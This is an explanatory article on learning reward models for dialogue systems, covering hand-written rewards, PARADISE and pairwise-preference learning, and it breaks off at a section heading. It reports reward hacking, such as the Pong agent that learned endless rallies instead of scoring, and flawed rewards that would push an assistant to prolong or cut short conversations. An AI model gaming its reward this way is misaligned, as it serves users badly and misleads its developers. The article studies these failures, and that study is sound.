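# Learning reward models for dialogue systems, with and without explicit user feedback

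## Dialogue as a decision problem, and the evidence about what users want

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a numerical score to an automated agent's behaviour, so that the agent can learn by trial and error to score higher. Engineers use one when nobody can write the scoring rule by hand. Dialogue systems, which converse with people by voice or text, are a standard case. People can usually tell afterwards whether a conversation helped, but they struggle to define helpfulness in advance in terms a computer could check. The score therefore has to come from evidence about what users want. Some of that evidence is judgements that users give when asked. Most users never give any, so the only evidence available from them is a record of what they did.

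*A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) divides dialogue systems into open-domain systems, which chat about general topics, and task-oriented systems, which help a user reach a specific goal. Task-oriented systems are the easier place to start because their conversations have a definite purpose.

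### A hotel assistant with a choice to make

Suppose a user asks a hotel-booking assistant for a cheap room in Cambridge near the station. The assistant can ask for her dates or list ten hotels at once. If it asks, she has to reply before she sees any hotels, whereas the list shows her some immediately, though a few may be full on her nights. The assistant's choice affects her next message and the rest of the conversation.

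Because each reply changes what comes later, researchers often treat dialogue as a reinforcement learning problem. Lin (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Bandits for Speech and Language Processing*, describes an agent that acts on an environment, receives a reward as the environment moves to a new state, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Training the assistant to imitate the replies in transcripts is an alternative, but Casanueva and colleagues object that the transcripts may not contain the best behaviour and that imitation ignores how an action affects the rest of the conversation.

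The vocabulary is small. The *state* is what the assistant knows at a given moment: cheap, near the station, no dates yet. Speech recognisers make mistakes, so many systems work with a belief state, a probability distribution over possible states, in which the assistant might put 80% on Friday and 20% on Sunday. An *action* is a move open to the assistant, such as requesting the dates or listing hotels. Designers often block some moves by rule, for instance an attempt to book before the user has specified any dates. The *policy* is the rule by which the assistant chooses its next action, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results; in dialogue, the turns of one conversation. After each action the assistant receives a *reward*, a single number. The *return* is the total over the conversation:

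$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $T$ is the number of turns, $r_t$ the reward at turn $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 (below 1, it makes later rewards count for less). Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. A request for dates may earn nothing at the moment when the assistant makes it and still be the right move, if it raises the chance of a good booking four turns later.

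Engineers can specify the actions and build software to track the state, but the reward is harder to specify. In *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) note that success in a board game or a pole-balancing exercise is well defined and easy to compute, whereas in a dialogue even the meaning of "success" is ambiguous, and the system does not know what the user came for. A user who books a hotel can tell whether it suited her, but the assistant sees only her messages.

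### Twenty points for success, minus one per turn

The usual way round the difficulty is to write a crude reward by hand. According to Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, most work on task-oriented dialogue gives a large reward for a successful conversation, a large penalty for a failed one, and a small penalty per turn to encourage brevity. The version that Su and colleagues used in 2015 gives nothing for failure, and its return is

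$$R = 20 \times \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}} - N$$

where $N$ is the number of turns and $\mathbb{1}_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the system provided all the information that the user asked for about something that met her constraints, and 0 otherwise.

The two constants make one success worth twenty turns. A booking that takes 22 turns therefore returns −2, while a conversation the user abandons after one turn returns −1, so the assistant would score higher by driving the user away than by helping her slowly. Such cases are probably rare, since successful conversations with a well-trained system tend to be short.

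A more ordinary distortion arises in conversations that go smoothly. Suppose the user in Cambridge has a job interview the next morning and badly needs to sleep, but hasn't thought to mention it. One assistant lists ten cheap hotels near the station, she picks the top one and gives her dates, and the assistant books it, all in three turns. Her room overlooks the goods yard and is noisy. Another assistant asks for her dates and whether anything else matters, hears about the interview, offers two quiet hotels and books one of them, in six turns. Both bookings count as successes because they meet every constraint she stated at the outset. The return is 17 for the noisy room and 14 for the quiet one, so a policy that maximises this reward will learn not to ask whether anything else matters.

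Many designers have added terms to the reward formula to fix its flaws. *An Asynchronous Updating Reinforcement Learning Framework for Task-oriented Dialog System* (2023) adds penalties for mistakes such as confirming a detail that the user never supplied. *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018) uses only task completion and a penalty for each step, but mentions that the naturalness of the interaction could be added. A more detailed reward does not necessarily help, though. In *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* (2022), plain success, scored 0 or 1, gave better results than a composite that adds 0.1 for each request for information, deducts 0.5 for each repetition and adds the share of tasks completed.

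There is some evidence that counting successes misses real differences between policies. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs and the Impact on Dialogue Policy*, kept the penalty per turn but replaced the twenty points for success with $5(q-1)$, where $q$ is an estimate, from 1 to 5, of how satisfactory the interaction was. He then trained policies on each reward with simulated users. For hotels in San Francisco, with a 15% rate of simulated misunderstanding, the success-trained policy completed 88% of its tasks and the quality-trained policy 89%. Estimated quality was 2.77 for the first policy and 3.17 for the second, which also needed fewer turns. But for San Francisco restaurants at the same rate of misunderstanding, success fell from 90% to 84%. The conversations involved no human users, and the quality scores came from the same estimator used to train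 the second policy, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

Measuring success also requires knowing what the user wanted. Researchers therefore assign goals to simulated or paid users, but the check can still be wrong. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) describes a test user told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The system found one and gave the number, but the user forgot about the address, said thank you and left. The user considered the dialogue a success even though it failed according to the instructions. The 2015 paper reports that, in the group's experience, paid users strayed from their instructions at least 20% of the time. The researchers discarded every dialogue where the user's verdict disagreed with the instruction-based check, so one system needed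 about 850 conversations to obtain 500 for training. This filter can't be used with real customers because their goals aren't recorded.

### PARADISE: fitting the weights to a questionnaire

If the constants 20 and −1 look arbitrary, one can ask users how satisfied they were and fit the constants to their answers. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a method for this. Users carry out set tasks with a system and then fill in a satisfaction survey. The evaluators measure how far each conversation achieved its task and what it cost, for example in utterances or in repairs of misunderstandings. Linear regression then finds the weights that best predict satisfaction from those measurements:

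$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here $\kappa$ is task success, measured as the chance-corrected agreement between the information the user and system exchanged and the information the task required. The $c_i$ are the costs, and $\mathcal{N}$ puts every measurement on a common scale so that the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ are comparable.

The paper illustrates its method with hypothetical data from two train-timetable systems and sixteen users, so the results are not evidence about real travellers. Regression yields a weight of 0.40 on success and 0.78 on repairs. One system succeeds more often but needs many more repairs, and it scores lower overall (−0.44 against 0.44), though the difference is not quite statistically significant.

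Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, trained ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone, on conversations with real users. She had considered simpler rewards and found each inadequate. For example, making users confirm every utterance lowers satisfaction without necessarily completing more tasks, while satisfaction alone doesn't measure whether the user got anything done. So she collected 219 conversations with 73 people, during which ELVIS randomly varied how it took the initiative and how it summarised a folder. Each person filled in a survey that covered, among other things, the ease of the task, the pace of the interaction and future use. She then used the fitted performance function as the reward for reinforcement learning. The resulting policy did significantly better than the random one in a small test with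 six new users and 18 conversations.

PARADISE is in effect an early and very small reward model. Once the regression has fixed the weights, evaluators can stop collecting ratings and predict satisfaction from the measurements, as Walker and colleagues point out. But the prediction still needs $\kappa$, and therefore a known task. The measure of success also doesn't distinguish better solutions from worse ones. A local train counts as much as an express, although finding the express may take a longer conversation. Walker and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn against applying a fitted function to other systems or tasks without testing it. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, still describes PARADISE as a widely used baseline, but adds that evaluators now use it much less for more sophisticated chatbots.

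### What a real user leaves behind

In the Cambridge example, the user is now a real customer with no assigned task and no survey to fill in. A developer might have roughly three kinds of evidence about what this user wants.

A user might tap a thumbs-down when the conversation ends. This is explicit feedback because she intends it as a judgement, and a star rating or a choice between two replies would also qualify. A thumbs-down directly shows that something was wrong, but not what. Accurate explicit feedback is hard to get. Real users often refuse to prolong a conversation to rate it, as Su and colleagues observed in 2016, and paid users frequently answer inaccurately. The system Su and colleagues built asked "was this successful?" only when its reward model was unsure, and it allowed for errors in users' answers.

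She might see the ten hotels and rephrase her request without giving a rating. She does this to get a room, not to grade the system. A developer who treats the rephrasing as a sign of dissatisfaction is using an implicit signal, which is something a user does for her own purposes and someone else interprets as evidence of how satisfied she is. That interpretation can be wrong, since the list may have been useful and taught her what to ask for.

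Or the company may have only a log showing that she opened the third hotel, went back, opened the seventh, asked about parking and booked. An unlabelled log like this contains no judgement, and no single step clearly signals approval. *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) starts from records of this kind. It reverses the usual roles by treating the user as the agent, the system as her environment, and whatever she was trying to obtain as the reward. Inferring that reward function from her actions, which are assumed to pursue it, is called inverse reinforcement learning.

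A developer can treat the same keystrokes as an implicit signal or as bare behaviour, although Li and colleagues refer to users' actions as implicit signals. Using rephrasing as a signal requires the developer to decide beforehand that rephrasing is bad. A developer who treats the log as behaviour instead assumes that the user was pursuing a goal with reasonable competence, and looks for a reward that would explain the whole path. However, the user doesn't choose every step of that path. Li and colleagues note that someone looking for a holiday cannot go straight to a booked hotel, because the system requires payment details first. That step will appear in every completed booking, so its presence does not show that users like entering their card numbers.

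It also matters whether the judgement comes from the user, who wanted the room, or from an annotator, whom a developer pays to judge the outputs. Ultes trained his quality estimator on the scores of three experts, who rated every turn of 200 telephone conversations between a bus-information system and callers with real journeys to make. The median of the three ratings became the label. He used experts because users' own ratings vary a great deal. Annotators are more consistent, but they work from the record of the conversation. An expert who read the three-turn hotel booking would see a prompt assistant and a valid reservation, and could not know about the goods yard. Paid test users hold the conversation themselves, but they pursue a goal that somebody else assigned. Su and colleagues say these users tend to stray from the task because they have no real need behind their requests.

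To train a policy on a thumbs-down, a rephrased request or a user's path through ten hotels, a developer must first turn that evidence into a number. This requires an assumption about how people judge or why they act as they do. What is that assumption for each kind of evidence, and how often is it true?

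## Learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

A comparison, in which a person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, is one of the simplest explicit judgements to ask for. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that a few hundred to a few thousand such choices can replace a hand-written reward. They trained simulated robots and Atari game players rather than dialogue systems, because those tasks have a true score that researchers can hide from the agent during training and check afterwards. Developers have since applied the same method, with the same assumptions, to the replies of language models.

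The team wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate. For example, few people could steer a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body, but anyone can see whether it has fallen over. An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, which makes it impractical for a person to score everything it does. With a reward model, the person judges less than 1% of the agent's behaviour and the model scores the rest.

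### Three processes running side by side

The system consists of two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and three processes keep updating them:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software cuts pairs of short segments out of the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person as video clips.
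3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

These processes run in parallel. The policy keeps training while the person reviews clips, and it switches to newer versions of the reward model as they become available. Because the reward changes during training, the team chose policy-gradient algorithms, which handle changing rewards fairly well.

People start comparing clips before the policy has learned anything. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons show a randomly initialized policy; in the Atari games, the first 500 do. After that, comparisons become less and less frequent. The aim is to have a usable reward model early and still collect some judgements of the agent's later behaviour.

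Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can choose the left clip, choose the right clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. The software stores the two clips with a pair of weights $\mu$, which is (1, 0) if the person preferred the first clip, (0, 1) if they preferred the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. It discards pairs the person could not compare.

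The contractors knew nothing about the algorithm. They were given a one- or two-sentence description of each task and told to choose the clip "in which better things happen". They were to count only events they saw and ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so they were not to prefer an Atari clip because the player had more lives left. Before comparing Atari clips, contractors also had to play the game for five minutes.

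### From a choice to a score

If someone prefers the left clip, that leaves open how much better it was and which of its frames made the difference. To get a score for every step, Christiano and colleagues assume that the person judges as if each step had a hidden reward. The larger a clip's total, the more likely she is to choose it:

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

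Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, $\hat{r}$ is the reward model, and $o_t$ and $a_t$ are what the agent observed and did at step $t$. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two totals, the formula simplifies to

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

so only the difference between the totals matters. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work similarly: the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one will beat the other.

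Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match people's answers as well as possible. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss. If $p$ is the predicted chance that the first clip wins, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two weights that record the person's answer, then one comparison adds

$$-\mu_1 \ln p - \mu_2 \ln (1 - p)$$

to the loss, and training minimises the sum over all comparisons.

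Suppose the reward model gives one clip a total of 1.2 and the other 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. If she does prefer it, the loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$. If she prefers the other clip, the loss is $-\ln 0.269 = 1.313$. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.813, which the model could reduce by moving the totals closer together. An answer that contradicts the prediction also pushes the totals almost three times as hard as one that matches it, because the slope of the loss with respect to the difference between the totals has a size of 0.731 instead of 0.269.

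Each answer compares whole clips, which in the robot tasks contain 15 to 60 steps, so it takes many answers to separate the steps that matter from the rest. If evaluators consistently prefer clips of a robot moving to the right, whatever else happens in them, the reward model will give high scores to the steps in which the robot moves right.

The formula underestimates how often people make mistakes on easy pairs. When two totals differ by 10, it predicts a chance of about 1 in 22,000 that a person picks the worse clip, but people sometimes press the wrong key. A single mistake would add 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random. In the earlier example, the prediction falls from 0.731 to $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.708$. Predictions now stay between 0.05 and 0.95, so one mistake adds at most about 3 to the loss.

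Errors can still hurt performance. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulated a teacher who reverses 10% of her answers. (A teacher who answers at random 10% of the time gets only about 5% of clear cases wrong.) The two algorithms tested, one of them a new version of Christiano and colleagues' method, both often did poorly with teachers who gave wrong answers. Letting the teacher declare ties or skip pairs did not cause this problem, and on a hard task with a four-legged robot it worked better than forcing a correct choice every time.

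### A constant added to every step

The comparisons don't settle everything about the reward. Suppose every step earns an extra constant $c$. For two clips of $k$ steps each, both totals rise by $kc$, and the difference stays the same:

$$(R_1 + kc) - (R_2 + kc) = R_1 - R_2$$

All the predictions also stay the same, so no number of comparisons between clips of equal length can determine $c$. But for conversations of $k_1$ and $k_2$ turns, the difference becomes $R_1 - R_2 + c(k_1 - k_2)$.

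In the hotel example, booking the noisy room took three turns and booking the quiet room took six. If a reward model gives the quick conversation a total of 1.2 and the slow one 0.2, it predicts a 73% chance that an annotator will prefer the quick one. Adding 0.5 to the reward for every turn raises the totals to 2.7 and 3.2, and the predicted chance falls to 38%. Comparisons between whole conversations of different lengths therefore contain information about $c$.

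Comparisons between excerpts of equal length don't determine whether a constant should be added to every turn's reward. This matters if the policy trained on that reward can decide when to end the conversation, because the constant then affects whether another turn is worth having. The usual hand-written reward for task-oriented dialogue includes such a constant, −1 per turn. A reward model fitted to equal-length excerpts could have +0.5 instead and match the annotators' answers just as well, and the policy might learn to keep the user talking. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that even with unlimited data, preferences based on summed rewards may fail to identify a reward that leads to the right behaviour if trajectories from the same state can have different lengths.

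Christiano and colleagues did not run into this problem because they removed all variable-length episodes from their experiments, though they did so for another reason. They wanted the agent to learn only from the comparisons, and ending an episode whenever the robot falls over also reveals something about the task. They also shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero. That is harmless when every episode lasts equally long, but in a dialogue system it would amount to deciding arbitrarily how long conversations should be.

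The scale of the rewards is arbitrary too. Lee and colleagues write the Bradley-Terry model with an extra factor $\beta$, the rationality constant, which multiplies both totals. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she becomes certain to choose the clip with the higher total. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ gives the same predictions, so comparisons can't distinguish a strong preference judged carelessly from a weak one judged carefully. Doubling all rewards doesn't change the best policy, but learning algorithms are sensitive to their scale. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues also used 0.05 in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), and report that the choice matters for stable training.

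### Which clips to show

Human time is scarce, so it would help to ask people only about informative pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models. Each learns from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so a comparison can appear several times or not at all. They normalised the three outputs separately and averaged them to get the reward for the policy. They also held back about 37% of the data from each model to check that it wasn't merely memorising answers.

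The software chooses which pairs to show the person by drawing ten times as many candidates as it needs and keeping those on which the three models disagree most. If the models' estimates of the chance that the person prefers the first clip are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the person's answer will be evidence against at least one of them. If all three estimates are 0.5, the models agree, so the software skips the pair, which may be a tie.

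The evidence that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement helps is mixed. Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation and found that it did worse than random choice in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues saw no improvement over random choice on Atari and went back to choosing randomly, partly because the ensemble slowed down their updates. But in Lee and colleagues' tests with the four-legged robot, choosing by disagreement did better than random choice, even though the simulated teacher called more of the chosen pairs ties. *UBP2* (2026) proposes another way to use a limited number of comparisons.

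### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues compared training on human answers, on the true reward, and on synthetic answers from a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. The synthetic answers show how well the method works when the judge never makes a mistake.

On eight simulated-robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons came close to agents trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. Agents trained with 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was higher for behaviour that usually comes before success, which makes a task easier to learn. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a simulated walking robot, where they did clearly better. The contractors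 making the comparisons had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which proved useful. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

The seven Atari games were harder, and people made 5,500 comparisons for each. With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. They eventually came close on Seaquest and Q\*bert, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved substantially but never caught up. Agents trained on human answers usually did about as well as those trained on synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often performed about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic answers. The researchers suggest possible causes, including mistakes, contractors who judged differently, and uneven working hours that concentrated the answers on a narrow range of behaviour.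 On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, training on human answers worked better than training on the true score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone and so scores almost nothing, but the contractors gave it credit for any progress towards the cars ahead.

These comparisons between people and the program are rough. Each human result comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. One of the researchers, rather than a contractor, supplied the answers for two of the eight robot tasks.

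The researchers also taught three behaviours for which no reward existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an agent playing the driving game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and assessed the results by watching them. They estimate that training on an Atari game costs about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage and about $25 for computing.

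The core of the method has changed little since then. *PrefMoE* (2026) still sums rewards over segments, applies the Bradley-Terry formula and counts a tie as half a preference for each side. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaces the human judge with a model that processes images and text. This model compares behaviors of a simulated robot arm, either in pairs or in larger groups. For the larger groups, the paper replaces Bradley-Terry with the Plackett-Luce model, which handles rankings of several items.

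### Do people add up the rewards they see?

People don't always seem to judge clips by their summed rewards. In Enduro, the contractors who rewarded a driver for gaining on other cars were judging where it was heading, before the game had given it a point, and this happened to help. Knox and colleagues argue that the assumption of summed rewards is flawed in general, and give the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Because the scrape lowers the total reward, the model based on totals predicts that people will tend to prefer the clip of the car that is about to crash.

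Their alternative is *regret*, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big( R_\sigma + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) \big)$$

where $R_\sigma$ is the total reward in the clip and $V^*(s)$ is the most that an agent could still earn from state $s$. Suppose every step costs 1 and the goal is five steps away, so $V^*$ at the start is −5. An agent that takes two steps towards the goal has earned −2 and can still earn −3, so its regret is 0. An agent that takes two steps away has also earned −2 but can now earn −7 at best, so its regret is 4. The model based on totals gives each clip a 50% chance of winning. The regret model puts the chance for the agent that approached the goal at 98%.

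This matters a great deal for dialogue because many turns in a good conversation prepare for later ones. Suppose an annotator compares an excerpt in which the hotel assistant asks for dates with one in which it lists ten hotels. The question achieves nothing within the excerpt, but she may still prefer it because she expects it to lead to a better booking. A reward model fitted on the assumption that she compares summed rewards would then assign a high reward to asking itself, and the policy might learn to ask questions that don't improve the booking.

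Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world, a simple task on a board of squares. Regret predicted those preferences better than total reward did, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce better policies. The regret model also makes assumptions, chiefly that people can recognise the best course of action when they see it, which is less likely when the judge is not an expert. It also requires estimates of $V^*$ for a reward function that the system is still learning. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its result, depending on how they are asked, so instructions may affect the outcome too. Christiano and colleagues told people to count only events in the clip, which pushes them towards judging as the formula assumes, but ordinary users of a dialogue system get no such instructions.

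### The Pong player that never tried to win

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time, using synthetic answers. The most striking failure came when they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. In Pong, a game in which two players bat a ball back and forth, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. They played extremely long rallies that kept repeating the same sequence of moves.

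According to the researchers, a reward model fitted to comparisons from the start of training captures only part of the true reward, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. Early clips show a player moving at random, so they probably contain many missed balls and few winning shots. A reward model can learn from them that missing is bad, but not that winning is good. An agent that never misses would then earn close to the highest predicted reward. If comparisons continued throughout training, people would also compare clips of the endless rally with clips in which somebody wins a point, and their answers could correct the model. Christiano and colleagues conclude that human feedback generally has to continue while the agent learns. Ibarz and colleagues later reported further cases of reward hacking on Atari, in which an agent scores highly on the learned reward without doing what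 its designers intended.

Similarly, a dialogue developer who fits a reward model to last year's conversations has data only on what the old system did. If training leads the new system to do something the old one never tried, the developer has no judgements of that behaviour in the data.

Clip length also mattered. In the robot tasks, the researchers would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results with single frames instead of clips. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a short clip, but beyond a certain length, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest length at which this proportional growth held.

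### Why not ask for a score?

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily, especially for the robots and for new behaviours such as the backflip. They report this from experience and give no figures. A comparison appears to contain less information than a score, and Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits per hour from each person.

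They tested whether comparisons are easier for the reward model to learn from by training it to predict the true total reward of each clip instead. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. In Atari, where they had in effect reduced each reward to its sign, neither approach was consistently better. The scores came from the simulator and contained no human error, so the results show that comparisons can work better on some tasks even when scores are perfect. They don't measure how much less reliable human scores are.

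Other researchers had already used preferences to train systems, on a smaller scale. By Christiano and colleagues' account, Akrour and colleagues used much the same approach in 2012 and 2014, but with small problems, hand-coded features and comparisons of whole trajectories. Because their clips were short, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli compared trajectory segments in 2012, but the preferences came from a computer simulation. Knox and Stone's TAMER method learned a reward from human trainers in much simpler settings.

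### Ratings of good listeners

Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012) learned a reward for dialogue from preferences in *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, five years before the backflip experiment. They wanted a system that listens attentively while someone talks. Such a conversation has no task to complete, such as a booking, and so no obvious event to reward.

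*Building Open-domain Conversational Agent by Statistical Learning with Various Large-scale Corpora* (Sugiyama, 2016) describes the method in detail. The team had 1,259 conversations in which one person talked and another listened, with every sentence labelled as one of 32 types, such as greeting, question or sympathy. Two outside annotators rated each conversation on a seven-point scale for how far they would have felt heard in the speaker's place. The team used only the order of the ratings, so if an annotator gave one conversation a 6 and another a 3, that counted as a preference for the first. Because people talking to each other rarely fail outright, the team also generated 200 random sequences and gave them the lowest rating. These and 500 of the real conversations made up a training set of 700 sequences, which yielded almost 150,000 pairs. The algorithm scores a conversation by adding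 up the estimated value of the listener's moves, and adjusts the reward whenever it ranks a pair in the wrong order.

The method discards the numbers because raters use the scale differently. In *Dialog Control via Preference-learning based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a Japanese account of the same work, Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012) give the example of a harsh rater who awards 3 to a conversation that a lenient one would give 6. They expected the two to still agree on which conversations were better, but the annotators agreed on the order of only 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Many conversations had received nearly opposite ratings, such as 2 from one annotator and 6 from the other. Converting ratings into preferences removes differences in strictness, but not disagreements about what good listening is.

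Even so, learning from preferences worked better than the alternatives. The team trained on one annotator's ratings and tested on the other's. The scores learned from preferences had a correlation of 0.200 with the second annotator's ratings, against 0.069 for a method that used the ratings directly as rewards. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which treats every conversation as an equally good example, could use only the 113 best-rated sequences in the training set and had a correlation of −0.001. All these tests used recorded conversations, and the learned policy was never tested in a live one.

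Sugiyama also considered an earlier method that asks annotators for new judgements in every round of learning, and rejected it as too expensive. Christiano and colleagues later made this affordable by showing people clips of a second or two, but annotators probably could not judge good listening from such short clips.

The two annotators' own ratings had a correlation of only 0.211, so a score of 0.200 was about as good as these labels allowed. The team therefore repeated the test on conversations where the two ratings differed by at most one point. This selection raised the annotators' correlation to 0.817, and the learned reward reached 0.363. The algorithm was also limited by its input, which included only the types of sentence and not what was said.

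## Reward modelling as a proposal for aligning agents

A year after the backflip experiment, a group mostly from DeepMind proposed reward modelling as a general way to make automated agents do what their users want. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) call the problem of creating such agents the agent alignment problem. They considered tasks ranging from answering emails to running a business, none of which comes with a score. They ran no new experiments. Instead, they discussed what would have to be true for reward modelling to work on such tasks, and warned that this research direction may fail.

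Leike and colleagues split the problem in two. The reward model learns what the user wants from her feedback, and a reinforcement learning algorithm learns how to achieve it. The user of the hotel assistant only has to say that the noisy room was bad, not work out that the assistant should have asked whether anything else mattered before booking. The algorithm has to solve the *credit assignment problem*, which is to trace a result back to the action responsible for it. Someone who taught the assistant by demonstration would have to solve this problem herself, and the assistant could hardly do better than she did.

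The split also makes failures easier to diagnose. If the assistant never asks about noise, a developer can write a conversation in which it does and score it with the reward model. If this conversation scores lower than the quick booking, the reward model has learned the wrong goal. If it scores higher, the goal is fine and the policy has failed to find the better behaviour.

### Can a model learn what a user wants?

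The first of the proposal's two assumptions is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues point out that most people can read other people's intentions, and that machine learning models have learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when given enough labelled examples. Some intentions may have no precise definition, in which case learning them is the only option.

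But a photograph of a cat usually contains enough to recognise the cat, whereas the transcript of the three-turn hotel booking doesn't include the job interview. Two users could have the same conversation, after which one sleeps well and the other lies awake above the goods yard. A reward model whose only input is the transcript must score both conversations the same, however many labels it is trained on. It could still learn that users are happier on average when the assistant asks whether anything else matters, but only if they rate the conversation after the night in the hotel. Ratings given at booking would favour the quick conversation.

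Leike and colleagues also limit themselves to one agent and one user, and leave aside whose preferences should count when people disagree. A company that trains one assistant on feedback from thousands of customers has to decide this. The two annotators who rated attentive listening for Sugiyama's team often disagreed about which conversation was better, so the reward model had no single intention to learn.

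### Is judging an answer easier than writing one?

The second assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If it holds, people can train agents to do tasks that people can't do themselves. Leike and colleagues support it with an analogy from computer science: finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They concede that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, since checking a bare "yes" requires working out the answer, but argue that it holds again if the user asks for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

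Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether she can take a painkiller with her blood-pressure tablets, and gets three fluent paragraphs explaining why she can. She couldn't have written the explanation herself, and she can't tell whether it is true. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay participants who didn't know where the answers came from rated even inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and were willing to act on them. Participants in *But it sounded confident* largely agreed in their judgements of accurate advice. They did better with inaccurate advice in some scenarios, but their reactions to it ranged from strong scepticism to notable agreement.

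Strictly, these results don't refute the assumption, which is about outcomes. The patient's doctor can measure an outcome such as a rise in blood pressure, but a thumbs-up given a minute after the reply records only how the reply reads. Evaluation may well be easier than production in medicine, yet the feedback a medical chatbot collects could still be unreliable.

Explanations do not reliably help either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions outside their expertise. A version of GPT-4 was right on 75% of these questions. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they talked to it, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, participants checked the model's long answers by searching online, and grew more confident in the answers even when the answers were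 wrong.

### Recursive reward modelling

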